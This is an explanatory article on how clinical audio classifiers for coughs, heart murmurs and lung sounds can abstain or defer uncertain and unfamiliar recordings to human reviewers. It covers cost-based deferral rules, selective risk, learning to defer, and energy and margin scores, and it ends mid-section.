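# Abstention and human review for uncertain or unfamiliar recordings in clinical audio classifiers

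## What clinical audio classifiers do and why some recordings go to a person

A clinical audio classifier is a program that labels recordings of body sounds, for example as cough or not cough, or as murmur present or murmur absent. The recordings may come from a phone, a wearable microphone or an electronic stethoscope. Developers build most of these programs with machine learning. They collect recordings that people have already labelled and adjust a model until its labels match. The model then labels every recording it receives, even when there is little evidence for the label. Abstention means giving a recording no automatic label. If the system then sends the recording to a person, the abstention is called a deferral.

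Counting coughs is the simplest use. Cough frequency tracks diseases such as asthma, and without a machine the count comes from the patient's memory or from someone working through a 24-hour recording (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *SECURE-AI*). Screening from coughs is more ambitious because the program must infer a disease (tuberculosis, pneumonia, COVID-19) from the sound. Lung-sound classifiers look for wheezes and crackles, and heart-sound classifiers look for murmurs, the noise of turbulent blood near the valves. Voice classifiers use recordings of people holding a vowel or counting aloud, and researchers have tried them on COVID-19 and chronic lung disease.

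A human listener could help more with some of these tasks than with others. Anyone with a recording can check whether it contains a cough, but hearing whether the person coughing has pneumonia is much harder, and perhaps impossible in many cases. *MultiSense-Pneumo* (2026), which describes a prototype for pneumonia screening, treats the cough as a weaker and less specific signal than a chest image, and warns that a low cough score should not override severe symptoms.

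### From microphone to label

Suppose a wearable cough monitor picks up a few seconds of sound. Solkhan and colleagues' system first resamples the audio to 32 kHz (32,000 measurements a second), scales it to a standard amplitude and cuts it into fixed-length windows. In *Robust Cough Detection With Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Attri and colleagues (2023) put the average cough at 1.5 seconds and tried windows of 1.5 to 10 seconds.

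The software then turns each window into a mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The frequencies are spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. A cough shows up as a short burst across many frequencies, while speech makes a more continuous pattern.

From here on the problem is one of image recognition. A neural network reduces the picture to a list of numbers, its internal representation of the sound, and a last layer converts that list into one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, then

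$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If a window has logits of 2.0 for "cough" and 0.5 for "not cough", the cough probability is about 0.82. The classifier that Solkhan and colleagues studied reports a cough at a threshold of 0.7, so it would report a cough for this window. Logits of 1.2 and 0.6 would give a probability of about 0.65, and the classifier would label the window "not cough" even though cough is the more likely class.

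Choosing that threshold means trading false detections against missed ones. *The COUGHVID crowdsourcing dataset* (Orlandic, Teijeiro and Atienza, 2021) recommends a threshold of 0.8 for its own cough detector, which uses decision trees and 68 hand-designed sound features instead of a neural network. At that threshold, 95.5% of the test recordings that the detector labeled as coughs were coughs, but it found only 80.8% of the real coughs.

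Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the classes in the training data, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same top probability, 0.82, as logits of 2.0 and 0.5, although the sizes of the logits may carry information of their own.

### Ambiguous recordings and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can have poor grounds for a label in two ways. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can abstain, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call the corresponding responses ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

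A faint murmur is a good example of ambiguity. Doctors grade murmurs by loudness, with grade 1 the faintest. *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds* reports an AUROC of 0.969 for murmurs of grade 2 and above, but 0.936 when grade 1 also counts as a murmur. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random recording with a murmur above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing. Grade 1 murmurs are harder to classify because they are very close to a normal heartbeat, not because they are unfamiliar to the classifier.

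People also find some recordings hard to classify. *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 PhysioNet Challenge, a competition built on 5,272 heart recordings from 1,452 patients in Brazil. A cardiac physiologist listened to the recordings, inspected them visually, and marked 7.6% of the cases "unknown". More training data will not necessarily resolve this uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that when two classes overlap in the features a model receives, extra examples only make the estimate of the overlap more exact. New information about the patient could separate the classes.

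Chen and colleagues give the example of a lawn mower passing the window while a cough monitor is running. If the network was trained only to distinguish coughs from speech, it still produces two logits for the mower, and softmax turns them into a probability that can be very high. Training draws a boundary between coughs and speech, and the probability of "cough" generally rises as a sound moves away from the boundary on the cough side, whether or not the training data contains any real coughs that far out. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, most classifiers of this kind learn $P(Y \mid X)$, how likely a label is given the sound, and carry little information about $P(X)$, how common such a sound was in training.

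A probability near the threshold is therefore a reasonable sign that a recording is ambiguous, but a poor way to detect unfamiliar recordings. Detecting the mower requires a measure of how far a recording lies from the training data, such as the energy and distance scores. Researchers call a recording in-distribution if it resembles the classifier's training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

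The two words don't separate real recordings cleanly. A cough recorded through a new microphone still belongs to a class the network knows, and "cough" is still the right label, but its spectrogram may look unlike anything in the training set. *MultiSense-Pneumo* lists what can change the spectrogram: the microphone, its distance from the mouth, background noise, how hard the person coughs, other respiratory conditions, and differences between people.

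A patient's age can also make a recording unfamiliar. In the PhysioNet data, about 71% of the cases are children from 1 to 11 years old, and all the recordings come from one model of stethoscope. An old man's murmur would be a known class of sound from an unfamiliar kind of patient. An abstention rule strict enough to reject every recording of a lawn mower may well reject his recording too, even though the classifier might have labeled it correctly. The classifier's probability is weak evidence of whether that label would have been right.

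### How the data can change between training and use

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) chose the test data in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* to cover covariate shift, label shift and new classes.

Under covariate shift, the recordings change but the correct label for any given sound stays the same. A new stethoscope is the standard example. Park and colleagues tested a published lung-sound model on recordings from another collection, made with an electronic stethoscope. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on data like its training data to 2.1% on these recordings.

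That startling number probably reflects more than a change of microphone. The model chooses among four labels, so random guessing would score about 25%. To score so far below that, the model must have made systematic errors, and differences in how the two collections cut or labelled their sounds could also have caused these. The result is good evidence that a lung-sound model can fail completely on somebody else's data, but weaker evidence about how much of the failure the device caused.

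Label shift is a change in the prevalence of each class, while the sounds within each class stay the same. According to Solkhan and colleagues, coughs make up 2% of ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and 22% of Coswara, a collection of respiratory recordings from volunteers. Such a difference affects a detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct. The cough detector of Orlandic and colleagues had 95.5% precision on a sample in which more than half the recordings were coughs. If it kept its sensitivity of 80.8% and specificity of 95.5% on 1,000 new clips, 222 of them coughs, it would find about 179 coughs and raise about 35 false alarms, for a precision of 84%. If only 20 of the clips were coughs, it would find about 16 and raise about 44 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 27%.

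No single clip in that second batch looks unusual, so a score that compares each recording with the training data will miss a pure change in prevalence. Correcting for the change requires rechecking the probabilities and the threshold on local data.

When a recording belongs to a new class, the correct answer is not among the model's labels. Park and colleagues fed their lung-sound model ordinary noises, and it classified speech, walking and laughter as lung sounds such as crackles and wheezes. They could not compute an accuracy for these recordings because none of the available labels was correct. A new disease would cause the same problem, but the error might be harder to notice because the disease's sounds could closely resemble those the model was trained on.

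### What happens after an abstention

In the machine-learning literature, "rejection" tends to mean any abstention. The term doesn't specify where the recording goes next, and there are at least four possibilities.

| Next step | Audio example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the recording | A cough counter drops the sound of a lawn mower | A real cough can disappear with the noise |
| Record again | A phone app asks for another cough | A second recording may be just as unclear |
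| Defer to a person | An expert assesses a child whose murmur result is "unknown" | The expert may be unsure too |
| Order a confirmatory test | An ultrasound scan of the heart | It takes equipment and trained staff |

Many published systems discard uncertain or unfamiliar sounds instead of sending them to a person for review. The pipeline of Chen and colleagues removes sounds it classes as unknown and sorts the rest into cough and speech. Solkhan and colleagues ask in their introduction whether uncertainty scores can identify the predictions that need human verification, but their wearable prototypes reject any candidate cough that lies too far from the reference coughs.

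Discarding recordings may be sensible for a cough counter, since nobody needs to listen to a lawn mower and one lost cough barely changes a daily count. In screening, however, a recording often represents a patient, and discarding it leaves that patient without a result. If the system also discards unfamiliar recordings, the patients left without results will tend to be those the training data covered poorly.

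Asking for a new recording makes sense when the problem is the recording itself. Orlandic and colleagues kept the non-cough files in their dataset partly so that developers could build apps that alert users who have not uploaded a valid cough. A quieter room or a better-placed phone can fix a bad recording, but will do little for a murmur that is faint in every recording.

The PhysioNet Challenge comes closer to real deferral. An algorithm labels each patient's murmur as present, absent or unknown, and patients labelled "present" or "unknown" would go to a human expert for a confirmatory diagnosis. The scoring reflects this by giving those two labels more weight. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, which describes software for the Challenge, gives the weights as five for "present", three for "unknown" (cases the annotator could not settle) and one for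 "absent".

*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) uses a method that can return a set of labels instead of a single label, and counts a case as deferred when the set contains both "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis". This is a fair way to score a model, but deferral is harder to arrange in practice, because a clinician who listened to the same cough might not know the answer either. The useful next step may well be a laboratory test.

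An ultrasound scan can find heart abnormalities that a second listener cannot hear. *Automated analysis of heart sound signals in screening for structural heart disease* compares an algorithm with echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart, in 98 children. The scan found an abnormality in 35 of them, and the algorithm had labelled 11 of those 35 as normal. Five of the 11 had an audible murmur, so a careful listener might have caught the problem. The other six had no murmur, so listening again would not have helped, and an abstention rule based on the sound would probably not have flagged their recordings either.

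### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a classifier with an abstention rule performs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define them with a classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, where $g(x)=1$ if the system keeps the automatic label for recording $x$ and $g(x)=0$ if it abstains. Coverage is the share of recordings that the classifier decides by itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those recordings:

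$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 recordings, labels 800 of them, and gets 40 of those labels wrong. Its coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%, and its selective risk is 40/800, or 5%. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue for also using their generalized risk when comparing methods over many thresholds. Generalized risk divides the 40 errors by all 1,000 recordings, which gives 4%. This is the chance that a recording entering the system ends in a "silent" failure, meaning a wrong label that no one has flagged.

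Selective risk is the error rate on the recordings a classifier answers. To judge whether abstention helped, it has to be compared with the error rate the classifier would have had if it had answered every recording. Suppose a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 recordings, gets 40 of them wrong, and refers the other 200 to a person. Its selective risk is 5%. If it would have got 60 of the 200 wrong, its error rate without abstention would have been 10%, so abstaining cut the rate in half. If it would have got only 10 wrong, the rate would have been 5% anyway, and a person has 200 recordings to review with no reduction in the classifier's error rate.

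There is also a tradeoff between coverage and risk, since a stricter threshold normally means fewer errors but more abstentions. A classifier that decides only its ten easiest recordings can look very accurate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this tradeoff, a curve of the error rate against the share of cases rejected.

Both numbers apply only to the population they were measured on, because Geifman and El-Yaniv's definitions assume a fixed distribution of inputs. A new microphone or a new age group breaks that assumption, so a hospital cannot adopt the 80% and 5% from another hospital's test. Selective risk in this simple form also counts every mistake equally. It is 5% whether the classifier misses murmurs in forty children or sends forty healthy children for an unnecessary scan.

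## When human review costs less than an automatic decision

Whether a screening program should send a recording to a human reviewer depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often the reviewer is right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies of classifiers that can abstain. Chow's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

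### Chow's rule with three costs

Suppose a program screens heart recordings and gives each patient a probability $p$ of disease. It can release the patient (clear them as negative without human review), label them positive, or send the recording to a reviewer. Let a missed case cost 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, and let correct labels cost nothing. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

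| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release | $50p$ |
| Label positive | $5(1-p)$ |
| Review | $1$ |

Review costs less than release when $1 < 50p$, which means $p > 0.02$. It costs less than a positive label when $1 < 5(1-p)$, which means $p < 0.80$. A perfect reviewer should therefore see every case with $p$ between 0.02 and 0.80. This includes patients with a 97% chance of being healthy, because releasing them costs 1.5 each on average, compared with 1 for review.

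In the simplest version of the rule, both kinds of error cost 1 and a review costs $c$, so recordings with probabilities between $c$ and $1-c$ go to review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if $c$ is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the program only has to place each recording on the correct side of the two cutoffs.

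Estimating the costs is harder than doing the algebra. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that people can assign meaningful costs in many applications, for example to an autopilot's decision to disengage. The PhysioNet Challenge defined a cost function for its heart-sound task, but a clinic with cheaper ultrasound or fewer listeners would need different numbers.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now give the reviewer 80% sensitivity (they catch 80% of the sick patients) and 80% specificity (they clear 80% of the healthy ones). The expected cost of a review becomes

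$$1 + 0.2 \times 50p + 0.2 \times 5(1-p) = 2 + 9p.$$

Comparing this with the two automatic actions gives the new band:

$$2+9p < 50p \iff p > \tfrac{2}{41} \approx 0.05, \qquad 2+9p < 5(1-p) \iff p < \tfrac{3}{14} \approx 0.21.$$

The upper limit for review has dropped from 0.80 to 0.21. At $p = 0.5$, a positive label costs 2.5 on average and a review costs 6.5, mostly because the reviewer would clear a fifth of the sick patients. If this reviewer hears nothing wrong, the chance of disease only falls from 50% to 20%. Releasing a patient at 20% costs 10 on average, against 4 for a positive label, so a positive label is the best action whatever the reviewer hears.

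Doctors face the same choice with diagnostic tests, which are imperfect, as human listeners are. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from a test's reliability and risks and from the benefits and risks of treatment. The doctor withholds treatment without testing when the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing when it is above the upper one, and tests only when it falls between them.

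If the listener is not accurate enough, there is no band of probabilities in which review costs less than an automatic decision. Review can reduce cost the most at $p = 1/11$ (about 0.09), where the two automatic actions each cost 4.55. Review by a listener with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity costs $3 + 18p$, which is 4.64 at that point, so no recording is worth sending to them. With these costs, sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than about 122%, compared with 100% for a coin toss, for review to be worthwhile on any recording.

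The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on all recordings, which is probably too generous. A faint murmur is often hard for both the classifier and a person to detect. If a listener with 80% sensitivity and specificity overall manages only 65% on the recordings that are hard for the classifier, the band shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.11. The formula should use the listener's accuracy on those hard recordings, because an average over a whole test set may overstate it.

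A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a heart-sound listener with 80% sensitivity lost as much specificity, the band would narrow from 0.05–0.22 to 0.06–0.19. This change is modest compared with the difference between a perfect reviewer and an 80% one.

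### The risk-coverage curve

When researchers have no agreed costs to work with, they usually draw a risk-coverage curve. They sort the test recordings by the classifier's confidence, let it decide the 10% it is most confident about, then 20%, and so on, and plot selective risk against coverage. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends the curve because coverage largely determines operating cost, so an administrator can see accuracy and cost on the same plot.

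A classifier's abstention policy can range from deciding every recording to deciding only as many as it can without making any errors, which may be none. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for linear classifiers there are data distributions on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input. This is a worst case, but it arises even under the favorable assumptions that a perfect classifier exists and no recording is truly ambiguous.

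Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on photographs show what a good curve looks like. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of small images from ten classes, but only 0.9% when it kept the 79% it was most confident about. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, they compared two confidence scores by using each to rank images for the same network, and kept the 60% of images each score ranked highest. The error rate was 10% when they ranked by the top softmax probability, and more than 20% when they ranked by how much the answers varied as random parts of the network were switched off.

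The first reviews normally remove the most errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's result that the rate at which errors fall as rejections increase equals the rejection threshold, provided the probabilities are right. Sending 100 more recordings to review therefore removes about 20 automatic errors when the recordings at the threshold each have a 20% chance of a wrong label, but only about two once the threshold has dropped to 2%.

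To compare scores over all thresholds at once, researchers take the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages. Lower is better. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{AURC} = -E\big[\ln(1-G)\,\ell\big],$$

where $\ell$ is again 1 for a wrong label, and $G$ is the share of recordings with lower confidence than this one. The logarithm appears because a mistake enters the selective risk at every coverage $c$ from $1-G$ up to 1, and each time the formula divides it by $c$.

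Traub and colleagues object that this weights confident mistakes too heavily. They instead propose the area under the curve of generalized risk, in which a mistake gets weight $G$.

| Share of recordings with lower confidence than the mistake | Weight in AURC | Weight in the generalized version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |

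With AURC, one or two very confident mistakes in a small test set can determine which score ranks best. Traub and colleagues found that switching to their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. Both measures are for comparing methods, but a hospital will run at one threshold and should read the curve at a coverage where it has enough staff to review the remaining recordings.

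Selective risk counts all mistakes equally, so a rate of 2% on 900 cases could mean that a system missed 18 of the 20 sick patients among them. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this kind in lung-cancer data. A correction reduced review by releasing more patients, some of whom later had the event the model was meant to predict. They also count positive labels as review work, since somebody has to act on them. By that accounting, automatically labeling the patients above 0.21 in the worked example doesn't save the clinic any labor.

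### A fixed number of review hours

Clinics rarely pay for reviews individually. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 recordings and has five hours of a technician's time. At three minutes each, the technician can review 100, so the classifier must decide at least 900 itself. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this the bounded-abstention model, which sets a minimum coverage, here 90%, and minimizes selective risk. The opposite version sets a maximum risk and maximizes coverage, which could require more review hours than the clinic has.

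Once the clinic has paid for the hours, the price of a review no longer matters and the problem is to find the 100 recordings that gain the most from one. For the reviewer with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the gain is the cost of the cheaper automatic action minus the cost of the reviewer's own expected mistakes:

$$\min\{50p,\; 5(1-p)\} - (1 + 9p).$$

The gain from review is about 1.1 at $p = 0.05$, 2.7 at 0.09 and 1.2 at 0.20, but −3 at 0.50. The clinic reviews recordings in order of gain, highest first, until the reviewers' hours run out or the gain reaches zero. This has the same effect as raising the price of review until the recordings selected fit the hours available. At a price of 2, for example, the range of $p$ sent for review narrows to 0.07–0.14.

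Since only the order matters, a score can be badly wrong as a probability and still pick the right 100 recordings. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point in defense of softmax outputs. The argument is simplest when both errors cost the same and the reviewer is equally good on every recording, because review then helps most where the classifier is least confident. With the costs used here, the recordings nearest 0.5 are the least certain, but sending them to this reviewer does more harm than good. The clinic has to rank recordings by the gain from review, which requires knowing roughly which score corresponds to a probability of 0.09.

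There may also be fewer recordings worth reviewing than people have time to review. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) tested a method that gives people the cases where the model's loss is highest relative to theirs. When people could take every case, the method gave them nearly all of the hate-speech data but left some galaxy images to the model, which suggests that people were less accurate than the model on those images.

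A live clinic also can't sort recordings that haven't arrived yet. It can either wait until the end of the day or base a cutoff on earlier days and accept that the workload will vary.

### Learning to defer

So far the classifier came first and the review rule afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the two together on records of human decisions. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's label for recording $x$, $y$ the true label and $m$ the person's decision, and let $r(x) = 1$ if the system defers. Their objective is to minimize

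$$L(h,r) = E\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the error rate of the person and the program combined. The best rule defers when

$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x).$$

If a human listener is right on 80% of similar recordings and the classifier's best label has a 70% chance of being right, the system should defer to the listener. Chow's rule is the special case of this comparison in which deferral carries the same penalty for every recording.

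This objective ignores the listener's time and weights all mistakes equally. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a deferral cost of $\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y] + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant added to every deferral. The cost $2 + 9p$ has the same structure, with separate weights for missed cases and false alarms.

A network can't learn directly from a count of errors, because small changes to the network usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag instead add one output for "defer" next to the class outputs, apply softmax to all of them, and minimize

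$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}},$$

where $q$ stands for the resulting values. The first term raises the true label's output. The second raises the defer output on recordings that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the example above (70% against 30% for the two classes, and a listener who is right 80% of the time) ends up with outputs of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. Deferral has the highest value, as it should.

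Training the two parts together lets a small model use most of its capacity on cases the person handles badly. If a listener is excellent with children's heart sounds and poor with those of older adults, a network small enough to run on a stethoscope could focus on recordings from older adults. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulations with linear models, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when they stopped training the classifier on examples that the simulated expert got right. With the standard loss, the two approaches performed about equally.

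The method needs a true label and a human decision for each recording. The label must come from a source other than the reviewer, which is an obstacle in audio. If developers used the PhysioNet physiologist's annotations as both the true label and the human decision, the reviewer would always count as correct and the system would learn to defer every recording. An ultrasound result could serve as the true label for heart disease, but someone would still have to collect listeners' decisions on the same patients.

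Not every training recording needs a human decision. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs, with a simulated person's decisions for 5,000 images and only true labels for another 50,000. They trained a model to predict where the person would err and used its predictions to fill in the missing decisions. The resulting system reached 96.3% accuracy and deferred 48% of the images to the person. A system that trained the classifier separately and compared its confidence with the person's reached 95.1% and deferred 21%. The simulated person alone scored 95.2%, so which system is better depends on the price of human time.

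The medical test used chest X-rays and simulated radiologists, who were more accurate when the image showed a support device such as a tube. Joint training gave a higher best AUROC on all five findings, by 0.016 to 0.043 for one simulated radiologist. A visible device makes it unusually easy to predict when an expert will be accurate, so this is only weak evidence about real listeners.

### When the probability is wrong

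Chow's rule assumes that $p$ is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Developers can measure and adjust for these errors on familiar recordings. Errors matter most when they move a recording across a cutoff. If the true probability is 0.10 and the classifier reports 0.15, the 80% reviewer still gets the recording. If it reports 0.01 instead, the program releases the patient at an average cost of 5, when a review would have cost 2.9.

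Unfamiliar audio can produce errors of this second kind without any warning in the probability. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule when some inputs come from outside the training distribution. It rejects a recording when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_k P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

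Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar recording and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of keeping an unfamiliar one. The first term measures ambiguity, and the fraction measures how much more common the sound is outside the training population than inside it. With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If both costs are 0.1 and a recording's top probability is 0.99, the first term is only 0.008, too small to reject the recording for ambiguity alone. But if the sound is twice as common outside the training population as inside it, the second term adds 0.2 and the rule rejects the recording.

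Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that a threshold on confidence alone can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lung-sound classifier trained only on crackles and wheezes assigns each a probability of 50% for a recording. It could produce those same probabilities whether the chance that the sound comes from a disease absent from its training data is 1% or 90%. The remedy requires $P_{\text{out}}$, which nobody knows in advance, so practical systems must approximate the fraction with another score.

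Learning to defer doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar recordings. Developers train the defer output on recordings for which they know both the correct label and the human decision. For a sound unlike any of those, the defer output is an extrapolation, just like the class outputs. It would be high only by luck, because training never rewarded a high value for such sounds.

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two methods that learn when to defer with five that set a threshold on uncertainty, using about 101,000 photographs of the retina. One learned method mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier was right about them. When the researchers added visual noise, that method deferred correctly classified images and kept the misclassified ones. The uncertainty methods did better overall,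 but only two of the five still behaved as expected under the noise. None of the models classified photographs from a new camera well enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral.

The study is fair evidence that learned deferral can fail on unfamiliar inputs, although neither of its learned methods used records of real human decisions. Such records might have helped on familiar images, but they would not have covered images from the new camera.

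The reviewer's accuracy on unfamiliar recordings is also unknown, since the 80% in the worked example would come from a test on familiar ones. If accuracy drops to 60% on recordings from a new device or age group, a review is no longer worth its cost at any probability, and the clinic would do better to record again or order an ultrasound scan.

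## Margin, energy and distance scores for uncertain or unfamiliar audio

Developers can estimate how ambiguous a recording is from the classifier's probabilities. To judge how unfamiliar it is, they compute other scores from the logits or the network's internal representation.

### Top probability, margin and entropy

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives the class it picks. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. When they gave random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%, so it was useless as a measure of confidence. It worked much better for ranking inputs. A real digit scored higher than a noise image 90% of the time,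 because most real digits got probabilities even closer to 100%. The same score separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.97 on digits and 0.87 on photographs from 100 classes.

The margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes:

$$m = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

With two classes, the top probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and entropy falls steadily as that probability rises. The margin $m$, top probability and entropy therefore rank recordings in the same order, and choosing between them only changes the cutoff value.

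Top probability, margin and entropy can disagree when there are three or more classes. Suppose a lung-sound classifier gives normal breathing, crackles and wheezes probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one recording, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The top probability is the same for both. The margin between the top two log-probabilities is smaller for the first recording (0.02 against 0.69) because two labels are nearly tied. Entropy is higher for the second (1.04 against 0.74) because the probability is spread more evenly across all three labels. The difference may be small in practice, since Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and its results closely tracked those of the top probability.

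### The energy score

Each of these scores ignores the overall size of the logits. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for finding unfamiliar inputs, keeps it:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}.$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, normally 1, and high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. At $T=1$ the sum is the denominator of the softmax function, so the log of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy, and the overall size of the logits cancels out. Liu and colleagues give the example of a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

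Three invented recordings show how the scores differ. The logits are for "cough" and "speech".

| Recording | Logits | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cough | (4, 1) | 0.95 | 3 | 0.19 | −4.05 |
| A lawn mower | (1, −2) | 0.95 | 3 | 0.19 | −1.05 |
| A cough while someone talks | (4, 3.8) | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.69 | −4.60 |

Abstaining when the margin is below 1 catches only the third recording, and abstaining when the energy is above −2.5 catches only the second. The ambiguous recording has the lowest energy of the three because two large logits lower the energy more than one does. By this score it is the most familiar sound in the table, which is reasonable because the network has found strong evidence for both of the classes it was trained on.

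Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Each training step raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others by the same total amount. Energy depends mostly on the largest logit and falls as that logit rises, so training tends to lower it for examples the network already gets right. A sound with few of the features the network has learned to detect, such as a lawn mower, should produce smaller logits and therefore higher energy.

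Low energy is therefore a side effect of training. The usual training loss is the negative log of the true class's probability, and adding 3 to both logits leaves it unchanged. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the mower from getting logits of (4, 1), which would give it the same energy as the clear cough. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) derives energy as the negative log of the input's probability density, up to a constant. But the derivation defines that density from the logits, so it doesn't show that the density matches how common a sound was in the training data.

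The temperature controls how much the smaller logits count. Near zero, energy is just minus the largest logit, while at high temperatures it approaches minus the average logit, plus a constant. At $T=10$ the three recordings have energies of −9.54, −6.54 and −10.83. The cough and the mower stay exactly 3 apart at every temperature, because their logits differ by 3 throughout. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones let more unfamiliar images through, so they recommend leaving it at 1. (Developers who calibrate probabilities with a temperature fit a separate one.)

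The main comparison used cutoffs that kept 95% of familiar images and tested them on six collections of unfamiliar ones. The top probability let through 51% of the unfamiliar images on average, and energy let through 33%. On pictures of textures, however, energy had a lower AUROC than the top probability, 0.85 against 0.89.

### Detectors with a single output

Many yes/no detectors end in one logit $z$ and a sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, instead of two logits and a softmax. This is the same as a two-class softmax with logits $z$ and 0. Putting those into the energy formula gives

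$$E = -\log(1+e^z) = \log(1-p).$$

Energy is then only another way of writing the cough probability. A confident cough with $z=5$ has an energy of −5.01, a borderline sound with $z=0$ has −0.69, and a confident non-cough with $z=-5$ has −0.007, close to the maximum of zero. High energy therefore means only that the classifier predicted no cough. A lawn mower with $z=4$ gets the same energy as a cough with $z=4$, so no energy cutoff can separate them.

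The mistake could be harmful in screening. If a clinic with a one-output murmur detector sent high-energy recordings to a human reviewer, the reviewer would get recordings from the patients with the most normal-sounding hearts.

A second output allows the energy score to carry information that the margin doesn't, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If a network always produced equal and opposite logits, such as (1.5, −1.5), energy would depend only on the margin. Developers can check for this by plotting energy against margin on a varied set of recordings. If the points fall on a single curve, the energy score is redundant.

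### Training with outlier sounds

Liu and colleagues also turn energy into a training target. Developers collect outliers, which are inputs that belong to none of the classes, and continue training with an extra penalty:

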